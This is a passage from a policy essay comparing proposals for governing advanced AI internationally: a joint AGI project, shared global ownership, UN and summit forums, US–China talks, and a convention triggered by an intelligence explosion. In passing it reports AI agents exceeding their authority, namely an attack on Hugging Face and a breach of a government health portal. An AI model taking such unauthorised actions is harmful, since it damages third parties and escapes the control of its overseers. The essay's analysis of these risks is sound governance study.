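The United States would share the cost with other countries. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If countries in good standing received their 10% free and everyone else paid the same price per share, the United States would pay 52 / 90, or about 58%, of the cost for 52% of the profits. The United States would also attract researchers who didn't want to help one country dominate the world, and would get priority access to its allies' chips.

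The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project together. MacAskill compares such a rival project to Airbus, the European company that ended American dominance of the passenger jet market. Some governments might threaten to attack American data centres. He accepts that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they expected another country to gain overwhelming power within a few years. The allies would join the joint project because they might otherwise have no say over AGI.

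These incentives may come too late. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders believe an intelligence explosion is possible, but he doubts they will. If they don't, the project would have to appeal to them mainly as a way to share costs.

Countries that stayed out of the project but remained in good standing could buy access to its AI and trade in products made with it. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with members.

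### China and the race

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would reject its inclusion. He encourages China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But even if China bought all the equity on sale, it would have only about 24% of the votes, and blocking a major decision takes more than a third. China could instead stop its own frontier training and accept the promise about sovereignty. Nobody could make the members keep that promise once they were dominant, which is the weakness Fearon describes.

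China might therefore race harder. Belfield proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. This plan also leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining projects, which would give a rival years to respond.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, tests this objection most directly. They point out that combining every Western company's chips could speed up development and still make it safer, because a bigger lead leaves more time to pause. If the United States were on track to reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42, a merger that saved the Americans six months would increase their lead from six months to twelve. But if China merged its own companies and also saved six months, the lead would return to six months, and both countries would reach AGI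 six months sooner.

They think China would probably respond in this way. It might also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan. A merged project could also lose time to bureaucracy. A government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. They admit they could be wrong, for example if China couldn't get enough chips to compete.

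MacAskill would accept faster development. He wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to stop when it needs to. He expects much more safety research to happen once AI systems can do it, which makes time after that point more valuable than time before it. This only works if the project slows down later; otherwise, the world would have given up time to prepare for no benefit.

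Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests restricting only the most dangerous AI abilities, especially automated AI research, and speeding up helpful ones such as forecasting. This might give outsiders less reason to race and companies less reason to object. The paper leaves open whether this is technically possible, and a system that reasons well about forecasts might also reason well about AI research.

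### Secrets and concentrated power

A project with nine governments would have more people who could leak its secrets than a project with one. Splitting the weights would help, because a spy in one capital would get only a useless fragment, but it would not protect training methods, which a researcher can remember and repeat. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its technical data, but an AGI project could not safely do that.

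It is less clear whether a joint project would be easier to steal from than several companies. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would also be a more valuable target, and thieves might start trying earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could also require separate companies to meet high security standards.

They worry more about concentrated power. Rival companies have the skill to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to keep selling good products to stay in business. A single project would face neither pressure and could keep its best systems to itself. It might promise to allow outside oversight and sell wide access to its models, but it could break those promises more easily than a company could ignore its competitors. Their best guess in 2024 was that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good,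 although they called the question very uncertain.

They were asking about one Western project, which need not have several governments in charge. MacAskill answers that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one of its members. Each government would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting a dictatorship, the chance that at least six did would be about 0.006%. But leaders influence one another, and their votes protect nobody if the country with most of the hardware can ignore the result. The argument for a coalition therefore depends on whether the kill switches and split weights would work.

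Forethought also describes some compromises. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable system.

MacAskill thinks an international project is probably the best feasible way to manage the transition to superintelligence, but he has little confidence in that view and expects many details of his design to be wrong. In the Forethought newsletter, he writes that he has become more hesitant since drafting the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would make a monopoly less necessary. The summary of his interview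 in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* presents the project mainly as a safer alternative to a purely American one.

### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests leaving development to companies and letting people around the world own shares in them. He calls this "basically the status quo", since people around the world can already buy shares in several companies that develop AI. He doesn't claim great confidence in the model, and offers it for comparison with proposals for a Manhattan Project or a new international organisation.

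In one version, a single American company would sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including those in rival countries, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The US government would regulate the company and could stop an unsafe product, but would promise not to nationalise it or impose special taxes on it. Some data centres would be abroad, which would make it harder for any government to seize the whole business. In another version, several companies would compete under similar rules.

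Bostrom mainly argues that courts and investors already know how to protect property, whereas a treaty organisation for AGI would be untested. Wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries would also have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. Governments could adopt the model now, while a treaty might take years to negotiate.

He also argues that the model is fairer than a national project. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned an AGI project equally and nobody else had a share, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. The difference is small, and people too poor to buy shares would get nothing directly under either arrangement.

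Votes could be distributed much less equally than profits. Bostrom gives an example in which ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000. If 1% of the shares were special, their owners would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a company could sell most of its shares to the world and leave control with a few people.

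The model is also less effective than a joint project at ending the race. If several companies compete, each still has a reason to hurry. If there is only one company, China may not want to rely on it because it must obey American law, and the US government might forbid it to sell its best systems abroad. Bostrom concedes that the chance to buy shares is not enough to make rivals abandon their projects today. But he argues that they would have even more reason to race against a purely American project in which they owned nothing, and that governments could add arms control treaties to his model.

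The one-company version resembles MacAskill's plan, which also sells shares and hires private developers. The main difference is what other countries could do if the United States broke its promises. Under MacAskill's plan, they could use the kill switches or refuse to unlock the model weights. Under Bostrom's, they could sue in an American court, though Congress could change the law the court applied, or they could seize the data centres on their own territory.

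## Talks, scientific panels and a planned convention

A body that only informs governments and convenes talks requires much less of them than an inspectorate or a joint project would, and several such bodies already exist. They can't stop a state from racing to build advanced AI, but they may change what that state believes about the danger and about its rivals.

### How talks could help without binding anyone

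In the two-state game described earlier, a government with C = 1 considers the gap between defeat and catastrophe as large as the gap between victory and defeat. Such a government should race if each racer adds a 15% risk of catastrophe. If scientists convinced both governments that the figure was 30%, each would do better to pause as long as it expected the other to, even without a treaty that changed the payoffs. An honest panel might also find that the risk was only 5%, and then a government that had been willing to pause might start to race.

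Talks could also stop an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose AI agents from China shut down an American hospital network, and American officials think there is a 30% chance that someone in the Chinese government ordered it. They expect that government to warn them promptly of 90% of accidents, and to give the same warning after 30% of deliberate attacks to pass them off as accidents. A warning would then lower the officials' estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack to 12.5%, while silence would raise it to 75%.

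But officials can only report what they know. If the Chinese government learns of only half of its companies' accidents in time, its silence should raise the estimated chance of a deliberate attack to just 35%. American officials who didn't know about this gap would still estimate 75%, and might retaliate for an accident. Even a company that wants to cooperate can take a long time to disclose an incident. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face eight days after the attack ended.

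A regular meeting also gives governments somewhere to bargain if their views change suddenly, for example after a disaster. American support for international control of atomic energy rose and fell within months in 1945 and 1946. A forum that takes two years to set up might open after the opportunity has passed.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than government representatives. They review existing research and write an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its chairs summarise the discussion, and governments are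 not obliged to act on it.

Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so they have no mandate to examine the military advantage that makes governments race. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. By contrast, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the UN should play the central role in governing AI, and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

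The usual model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its first report, in 1990, helped governments negotiate a climate convention two years later. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half since then, so agreement on the science did not produce agreement on who should bear the cost. Climate scientists also had decades of measurements, whereas an annual report on AI may describe systems that developers have already replaced.

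### Summits, safety institutes and China's proposal

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and have since been held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments and companies attend by invitation. The meetings have produced declarations, voluntary safety commitments from companies, and an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. The next summit will be in Switzerland, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a report on an event held alongside the New Delhi summit.

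At that event Mathias Cormann, head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, said the most urgent task was to build a shared system for transparency and incident reporting. Companies can already describe their safety practices publicly under a code of conduct the G7 agreed in 2023. Cormann said a common format for reporting incidents might grow into an international response centre. Nobody settled what legal authority such a centre would have.

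Smaller countries may have the most to gain from this work, because they can't control systems built elsewhere. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo compared it to aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft only after extensive tests and simulations. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, described a safety network that Southeast Asian countries created in 2025, but warned that standards have no effect unless a national agency can enforce them.

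The government institutes that test advanced models have had their own network since November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. The institutes have run joint tests to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same model, which an inspectorate would also need to know. The network can't compel a company to submit a model.

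In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal focused on common rules and help for developing countries, and did not include a right to inspect laboratories or limit what they build. The organisation might attract countries that resent American export controls. But if the United States and its allies stayed out, the world would have two forums, each without one of the two leading AI powers.

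| Forum | Who takes part | What it can require | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Nothing | Annual reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Nothing | A summary by the chairs |
| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Nothing | Declarations, voluntary commitments and a scientific report |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Nothing | Joint tests and methods |
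| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any country, as China proposed it | No power to inspect or limit | A plan for common rules and shared access |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nothing so far | An agreement to set up an incident channel |

### The American–Chinese dialogue

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

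EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the job. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government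 health data portal. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Bessent gave the second exchange a wider purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such comparisons would reveal less than an inspection, but they could help each side judge whether the other took safety seriously.

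Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which actions count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

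The leaders' meeting doesn't seem to have counted as the promised exchange. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had set the next session for 27 November. Five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It isn't clear whether the session took place.

Talks between the two armed forces have also resumed. A working group on crisis communication met for the first time on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. But China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A government that wants to show anger may cut off a channel during the kind of crisis the channel was meant for. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a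 habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this makes it harder to agree on anything that would slow either side.

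### Calls to slow down, and Trump's opposition

Some of the pressure to slow down comes from AI companies themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of their progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company promised to move more slowly. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. Based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators might make coordination easier by reporting cheating quickly.

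On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also applies only to American companies, so it gives China no assurance about what the US government will do.

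In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he also said both leaders wanted regulations, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he favoured some minimal safeguards, which he and Xi had not defined. These statements are compatible if he would accept a few bilateral understandings but no international regulator. A body with no powers may therefore be the only kind his government would join.

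### MacAskill's convention

In a note that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill proposes a meeting that would begin without powers but could create them. He describes the plan as a sketch that he doesn't intend to develop further. It has four steps:

1. Experts agree in advance on signs that an intelligence explosion is beginning. The signs could include AI benchmarks, investment and economic growth, but a panel of experts would make the final decision.
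2. The United States promises to stop frontier AI development for one month once the panel declares that the threshold has been crossed.
3. During that month it hosts a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and don't try to steal model weights or commit other hostile acts.
4. The delegates draft treaties on problems that existing law barely covers.

Those problems go far beyond limits on AI. MacAskill's list includes new weapons of mass destruction, ownership of resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, the incomes of people whose work has lost its value, and the rights of any AI systems that might be conscious. He also wants room for problems nobody has thought of yet.

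The other delegates would give advice, but the United States would probably still make the decisions. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the UN, whose charter he says was almost entirely an American text. He considers a more equal arrangement but thinks the United States would be much less likely to support it.

He has several reasons to delay the decisions until the threshold. Declaring that it had been reached would give politicians a clear moment to act, which gradual change does not. More leaders would take an intelligence explosion seriously if they could see it starting, and they would know more about how it was likely to unfold. AI systems would also be good enough by then to help delegates work through difficult questions. But the threshold has to come before one country is far more powerful than the rest, so that others can still bargain, for example by withholding chipmaking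 equipment.

There is also a case for deciding earlier, because governments that don't yet know who will win have reason to accept terms that protect the loser. By the time an intelligence explosion begins, the leader will probably know that it is ahead. A reader commenting on the note adds that countries might offer larger concessions now if they doubted they would ever have to honour them. MacAskill regards immediate regulation as the most compelling alternative to his plan, but he expects a scheduled convention to encourage work on regulation in advance.

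### Whether the panel could call it at the right time

The panel would have to judge how much progress had sped up, which experts find hard to measure. METR thought progress at Anthropic might have sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the threshold had been a doubling, the panel could have defended either finding that it had been reached or finding that it hadn't.

Even a good panel might raise many false alarms, because the event it is looking for is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the explosion begins in any given quarter. If a panel recognises it 90% of the time and wrongly declares it in 5% of the other quarters, about half of its declarations would be wrong. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would make about 83% of its declarations correct, but stricter standards would probably also make it miss more real cases.

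MacAskill sees no significant downside to calling the convention if progress turns out to be slow. A one-month delay would do little harm by itself, but governments that had stopped work and sent delegates unnecessarily might ignore the next declaration. The commenter raises a different danger, that everyone waits for a dramatic moment that never comes and neglects harms that build up gradually.

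A late declaration would be worse if progress were very fast. If delegates took six weeks to assemble while AI capability doubled every two weeks, the systems would be eight times as capable when the talks opened. With a doubling time of six months, they would be only about 17% more capable. MacAskill suggests agreeing in advance that the pause will start as soon as the panel makes its declaration. He thinks a takeoff lasting only days or weeks is very unlikely, and his best guess is several months or a few years.

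### Why the leader might not stop

The United States would give up little by pausing for one month if its lead was large. In the earlier example of a six-month lead with capability doubling every two weeks, a four-week pause that rivals ignored would reduce the leader's advantage from about 8,000 times to about 2,000 times. A country only one month ahead would lose its whole lead, and MacAskill accepts that the plan could fail in that case.

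He argues that the United States would gain in return, because other countries would have less reason to steal its models, cut off its chip supplies or attack it. Political leaders may also fear an intelligence explosion because it could threaten their own positions, and some care about more than national advantage. These motives may persuade a government that already believes an intelligence explosion is near. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that his government would currently refuse, and a later president could cancel any promise he made.

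MacAskill also suggests that AI researchers could force the pause by forming a union and refusing to work unless the government kept its promise. Their bargaining power would be greatest before AI systems could do their jobs, but the strike would be needed at the threshold, when the companies might be close to managing without them.

Verification is another difficulty. Countries would earn a seat by proving that they had paused, but the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues found that states are years away from being able to check what a rival's data centres compute. Inspectors couldn't set up a verification system during the month of the convention, so governments would have to build one beforehand, without knowing when they would need it. Otherwise, delegates would have to rely on intelligence and promises.

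Another problem is that nobody could make a dominant United States obey the treaties. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, and that the delegates could agree to continue development only through an international project. Such a project would give the other countries some protection if they controlled part of the hardware, but negotiating it would be a large task for one month.

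### What delegates could do in a month

MacAskill's list has ten subjects, so delegates who took them in turn would have three days for each. The 1945 conference that completed the UN Charter lasted two months, and it started from a draft prepared by the great powers. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MacAskill cites as a success. The agreements creating Intelsat took two years, although they covered a single technology and mostly involved allies.

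He answers that most of a new constitution is drafted before its convention meets, and that think tanks would have more reason to prepare if they knew this one was coming. AI systems might also draft texts and find contradictions between them in hours. But they couldn't settle what a government was willing to concede, and delegates might not trust advice from a system built by the country they were negotiating with.

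After a treaty is signed, it must still be ratified. In the United States, this requires approval by two-thirds of the senators voting and often takes months or years, but the companies could resume work after thirty days. MacAskill hopes the delegates would extend the pause if they needed more time. They could also agree first on a few temporary bans, such as one on claiming resources in space, and leave the permanent rules for later.

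## One central body or several, and how to keep it from becoming permanent

If a convention like MacAskill's succeeded, it would leave behind institutions that could outlast the emergency. A body strong enough to stop one state from dominating the world would have to be able to inspect and shut down every large data centre. Anyone who captured the body would gain those powers. Even if nobody did, its founders could write their own privileges and moral views into rules that later generations could not change.

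### The danger of a single highest authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise left people alone. An AI inspectorate would be far from a singleton, since its member states would keep their armies and could expel the inspectors. A joint project that gained a decisive strategic advantage might become a singleton immediately.

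Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and prevent a scramble to use up the resources of space. People who set one up in advance might also share its benefits more fairly than a state that became one by winning a race. But everyone would depend on the same decisions. When an ordinary country adopts a ruinous policy, its citizens can emigrate, other states can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better-run places. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. A good one might preserve many different societies, but a later ruler could abolish them.

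Bryan Caplan makes these outside rivals central to his case against world government in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). A totalitarian regime can keep its officials from losing faith by cutting them off from freer countries, as Communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from abroad, and in time its rivals become strong enough to remove it. A world government would not face this choice because it would have no rivals. Misery alone wouldn't end it either. Communist rule was very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Having several governments helps only if at least one of them is free. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the world, so officials in each have no better society to compare their own with.

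Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically and grow gradually. For example, states might create a global environmental agency and put pressure on those that refused to join. Because environmental policy affects most of the economy, the agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

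A world without a central body might also end up under a single ruler, so the gap between 0.1% and 25% doesn't settle whether to create one. If the body had a 10% chance of growing into a world government, it would create a 2.5% risk of lasting tyranny, using Caplan's 25%. If a state that won the race outright had a 50% chance of becoming such a tyranny, the body would have to reduce the chance of that victory by at least five percentage points to offset the risk it created.

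Bostrom raised a similar objection in correspondence with Caplan. He suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the status quo does, since one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. Caplan answered that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves long enough to do this. Their disagreement is partly about how quickly followers catch up. If followers catch up within months and progress is slow, a central body looks more dangerous than the alternative and less necessary.

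### One body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one central body with several, drawing on the history of other international organisations. One concern it raises is forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever organisation is likely to give it the answer it wants.

| Consideration | One central body | Several overlapping bodies |
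|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can set common rules and influence other organisations | May issue conflicting rules that nobody has the authority to reconcile |
| Cost | One staff and one set of meetings | Duplicated work, and more meetings than poor countries and campaigners can attend |
| Speed | Slow to negotiate, especially with many members | Small groups that already agree can start sooner |
| Brittleness | A failure or a takeover by special interests affects everything | Some bodies may carry on when others fail |
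| Participation | Strict rules may keep powerful states out | States can join some agreements and refuse others |
| Forum shopping | Harder | Easier, which can break a deadlock or weaken the rules |

Environmental policy provides a good argument for centralisation. It has hundreds of treaties, and no organisation has authority over all of them. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol worsened the climate change that other treaties were meant to limit, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a remedy. Overlapping AI bodies could make a similar mistake if one promoted free access to models for poor countries while another tried to stop dangerous models from spreading.

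Trade negotiations show how including more countries can slow agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 countries. The later talks also covered harder subjects, such as services and intellectual property, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay. But if AI capability doubled every six months, it would double about 15 times during 91 months of talks.

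Those talks created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which Cihon and colleagues use as their main example of effective central authority. They caution that the WTO had American support from the start, so some of its authority may have been American power. A body that the leading AI states opposed would lack that advantage.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect a "regime complex" to govern AI, meaning a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks and networks of cities. Klein and Patrick would divide the work on AI into four tasks: understanding the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security.

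They think this arrangement suits AI because governments have to make progress on all four tasks at once, and each task may need different members. For instance, every country could help decide how to share the benefits, while a small group of countries that trust one another could handle a military question. Governments could also begin with informal promises instead of waiting years for a treaty. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports the same approach, citing Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and water supplies, where governments, private groups and local people often share control.

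Klein and Patrick accept that the bodies might leave gaps, duplicate one another's work and give rivals more chances to set up competing organisations. They advise agreeing on common principles first, and they regard cyberspace, where the great powers never managed to do so, as a warning.

Whether several bodies are less brittle than one depends on how they divide the work. Suppose a single central body has a 10% chance of failing, and five separate bodies each have the same chance and fail independently. If any of the five could do the whole job, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.001%. If each had a separate and essential task, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 41%. Klein and Patrick's division of labour is closer to the second case, so it gives up some of the resilience that people expect from a decentralised system.

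*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the idea of overlapping institutions fits commercial AI reasonably well but not strategic AI, which rival military blocs develop separately. The American and Chinese armed forces have no shared organisations that could gradually coordinate their programmes. According to the paper, a comprehensive global regime isn't likely to overcome this division either, so its argument is as much a problem for a central body as for several overlapping ones.

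Cihon and colleagues argue that the details of a design matter more than the choice between one body and several. A well-designed central body with a manageable mandate could be best, but locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective body that survived could also block attempts to build a better one. In 2020 they recommended monitoring whether existing bodies conflicted, coordinated and filled gaps before anyone decided to centralise. This is sensible if AI develops gradually, but if an intelligence explosion takes a year, governments could spend most of that year finding out that their institutions don't work.

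### Expiry dates and the Security Council veto

Cihon and colleagues suggest several ways to keep a central body adaptable, including expiry dates, regular renegotiation and a modular structure that lets members add or replace parts. The United Nations shows how a promise of renegotiation can fail. In 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China gave themselves permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its important decisions. The veto had no end date, but many smaller countries objected, and as a concession the UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider by its tenth annual session whether to hold a review conference.

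In 1955 the UN General Assembly agreed to hold a conference to review the Charter "at an appropriate time", but it has never taken place. Members enlarged the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 in 1965, but the new seats were non-permanent and had no veto. Any amendment to the Charter needs the approval of all five permanent members, so each can protect its veto indefinitely. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can each block amendments to that treaty in the same way.

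Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major changes in global institutions have followed crises, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. A crisis can lead governments to accept a strong body, but it also lets whoever is most powerful then write the rules.

An expiry date is a better safeguard than a promised review, because the privileged members have to win everyone's consent again. But members also need to decide what happens if the new talks fail. If the old terms continue, the states that benefit from them have a strong incentive to block a deal. If the whole agreement lapses, weaker members lose their protection and the strongest is free to do as it likes. As a compromise, the privileges could lapse while the inspections and limits continue.

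Even this plan could fail because of its timing. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to take between several months and a few years, but his draft treaty for a joint project allows up to five years after AGI to agree on permanent terms. The members might not renegotiate until one of them had become dominant, and nobody could then make that member give up its privileges on the agreed date. Setting the deadline earlier, such as at the first sign that AI was automating its own development, would leave the other members with more bargaining power.

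### Votes, mandates, courts and exits

In their note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar propose fixed voting shares, with larger countries getting more votes. They would fix the shares because advanced technology could let a government create huge numbers of digital citizens. If each person had one vote, a country of 50 million people with two billion digital citizens would outvote India. They would give larger countries more votes because, if each country had one vote, a nation of 3.4 million people would have about a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. They acknowledge that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

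A supermajority rule, such as a two-thirds requirement, protects minorities from sudden changes but also protects old privileges. With the 52% that MacAskill's design gives it, the United States could block any reduction in its own share. Once dominant, it could also ignore a vote it had lost, because a voting rule restrains a state only while other members can use force or refuse to cooperate.

Narrow mandates are meant to prevent the growth that Caplan fears. An inspectorate might have authority to count chips and check large training runs, but no power over what people say, sell or believe. However, an organisation can influence matters outside its mandate. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade restrictions because they feared a clash with WTO rules. If an organisation exceeds its mandate, its members can normally correct it by cutting its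 budget or withdrawing their staff. But a dominant member could fund the organisation alone and use the inspectors as spies.

Courts could rule on whether the body had exceeded its powers, but international courts depend on governments to carry out their judgments. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. From 2017 it also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear new cases.

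Domestic courts may do better, at least in a democracy. If the treaty were part of American law, judges, Congress and voters could hold a president who broke it to account. Officials and soldiers could also refuse to carry out an illegal order. This protection would weaken as AI systems took over their jobs, unless developers built those systems to refuse illegal orders too.

A right to leave is of little use to a member that cannot manage on its own. A small country that left a joint project could lose the AI its hospitals and power stations relied on, while a dominant member could leave and keep the data centres on its own territory. Individuals also need a way to leave. *The Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, an essay from the Cato Institute, points out that people who disliked a world government's policies could not escape them by moving to another country. A body that left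 immigration, taxes and most other laws to its members would preserve some of that choice.

### Postponing irreversible choices

Some decisions would be hard to reverse even if the body that made them later closed. For example, the first group to settle another star system might hold it indefinitely, so states could agree to postpone such claims until people have had more time to think about who should own what. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from claiming territory in space, but it leaves unclear who owns the materials that a company mines there. A country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

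The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is an encouraging precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty froze these claims without deciding whether any were valid, and the freeze has lasted more than sixty years. But the claimants had little to gain from breaking it, because Antarctica was remote and costly to exploit. Space, by contrast, might become much more valuable if machines could build mines and factories there by themselves.

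Forethought warns that a project with superintelligence might seize resources in space and stop others from following. A dominant state could therefore break a ban on claiming those resources, and its rivals might have no rockets or weapons able to stop it. The ban would be easier to enforce if several countries could still reach space and share evidence of violations. Even if they couldn't, the ban would still have some value, because a government that had publicly promised to wait might find it harder to justify breaking the ban to its own citizens.

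### A coalition of democracies or universal membership

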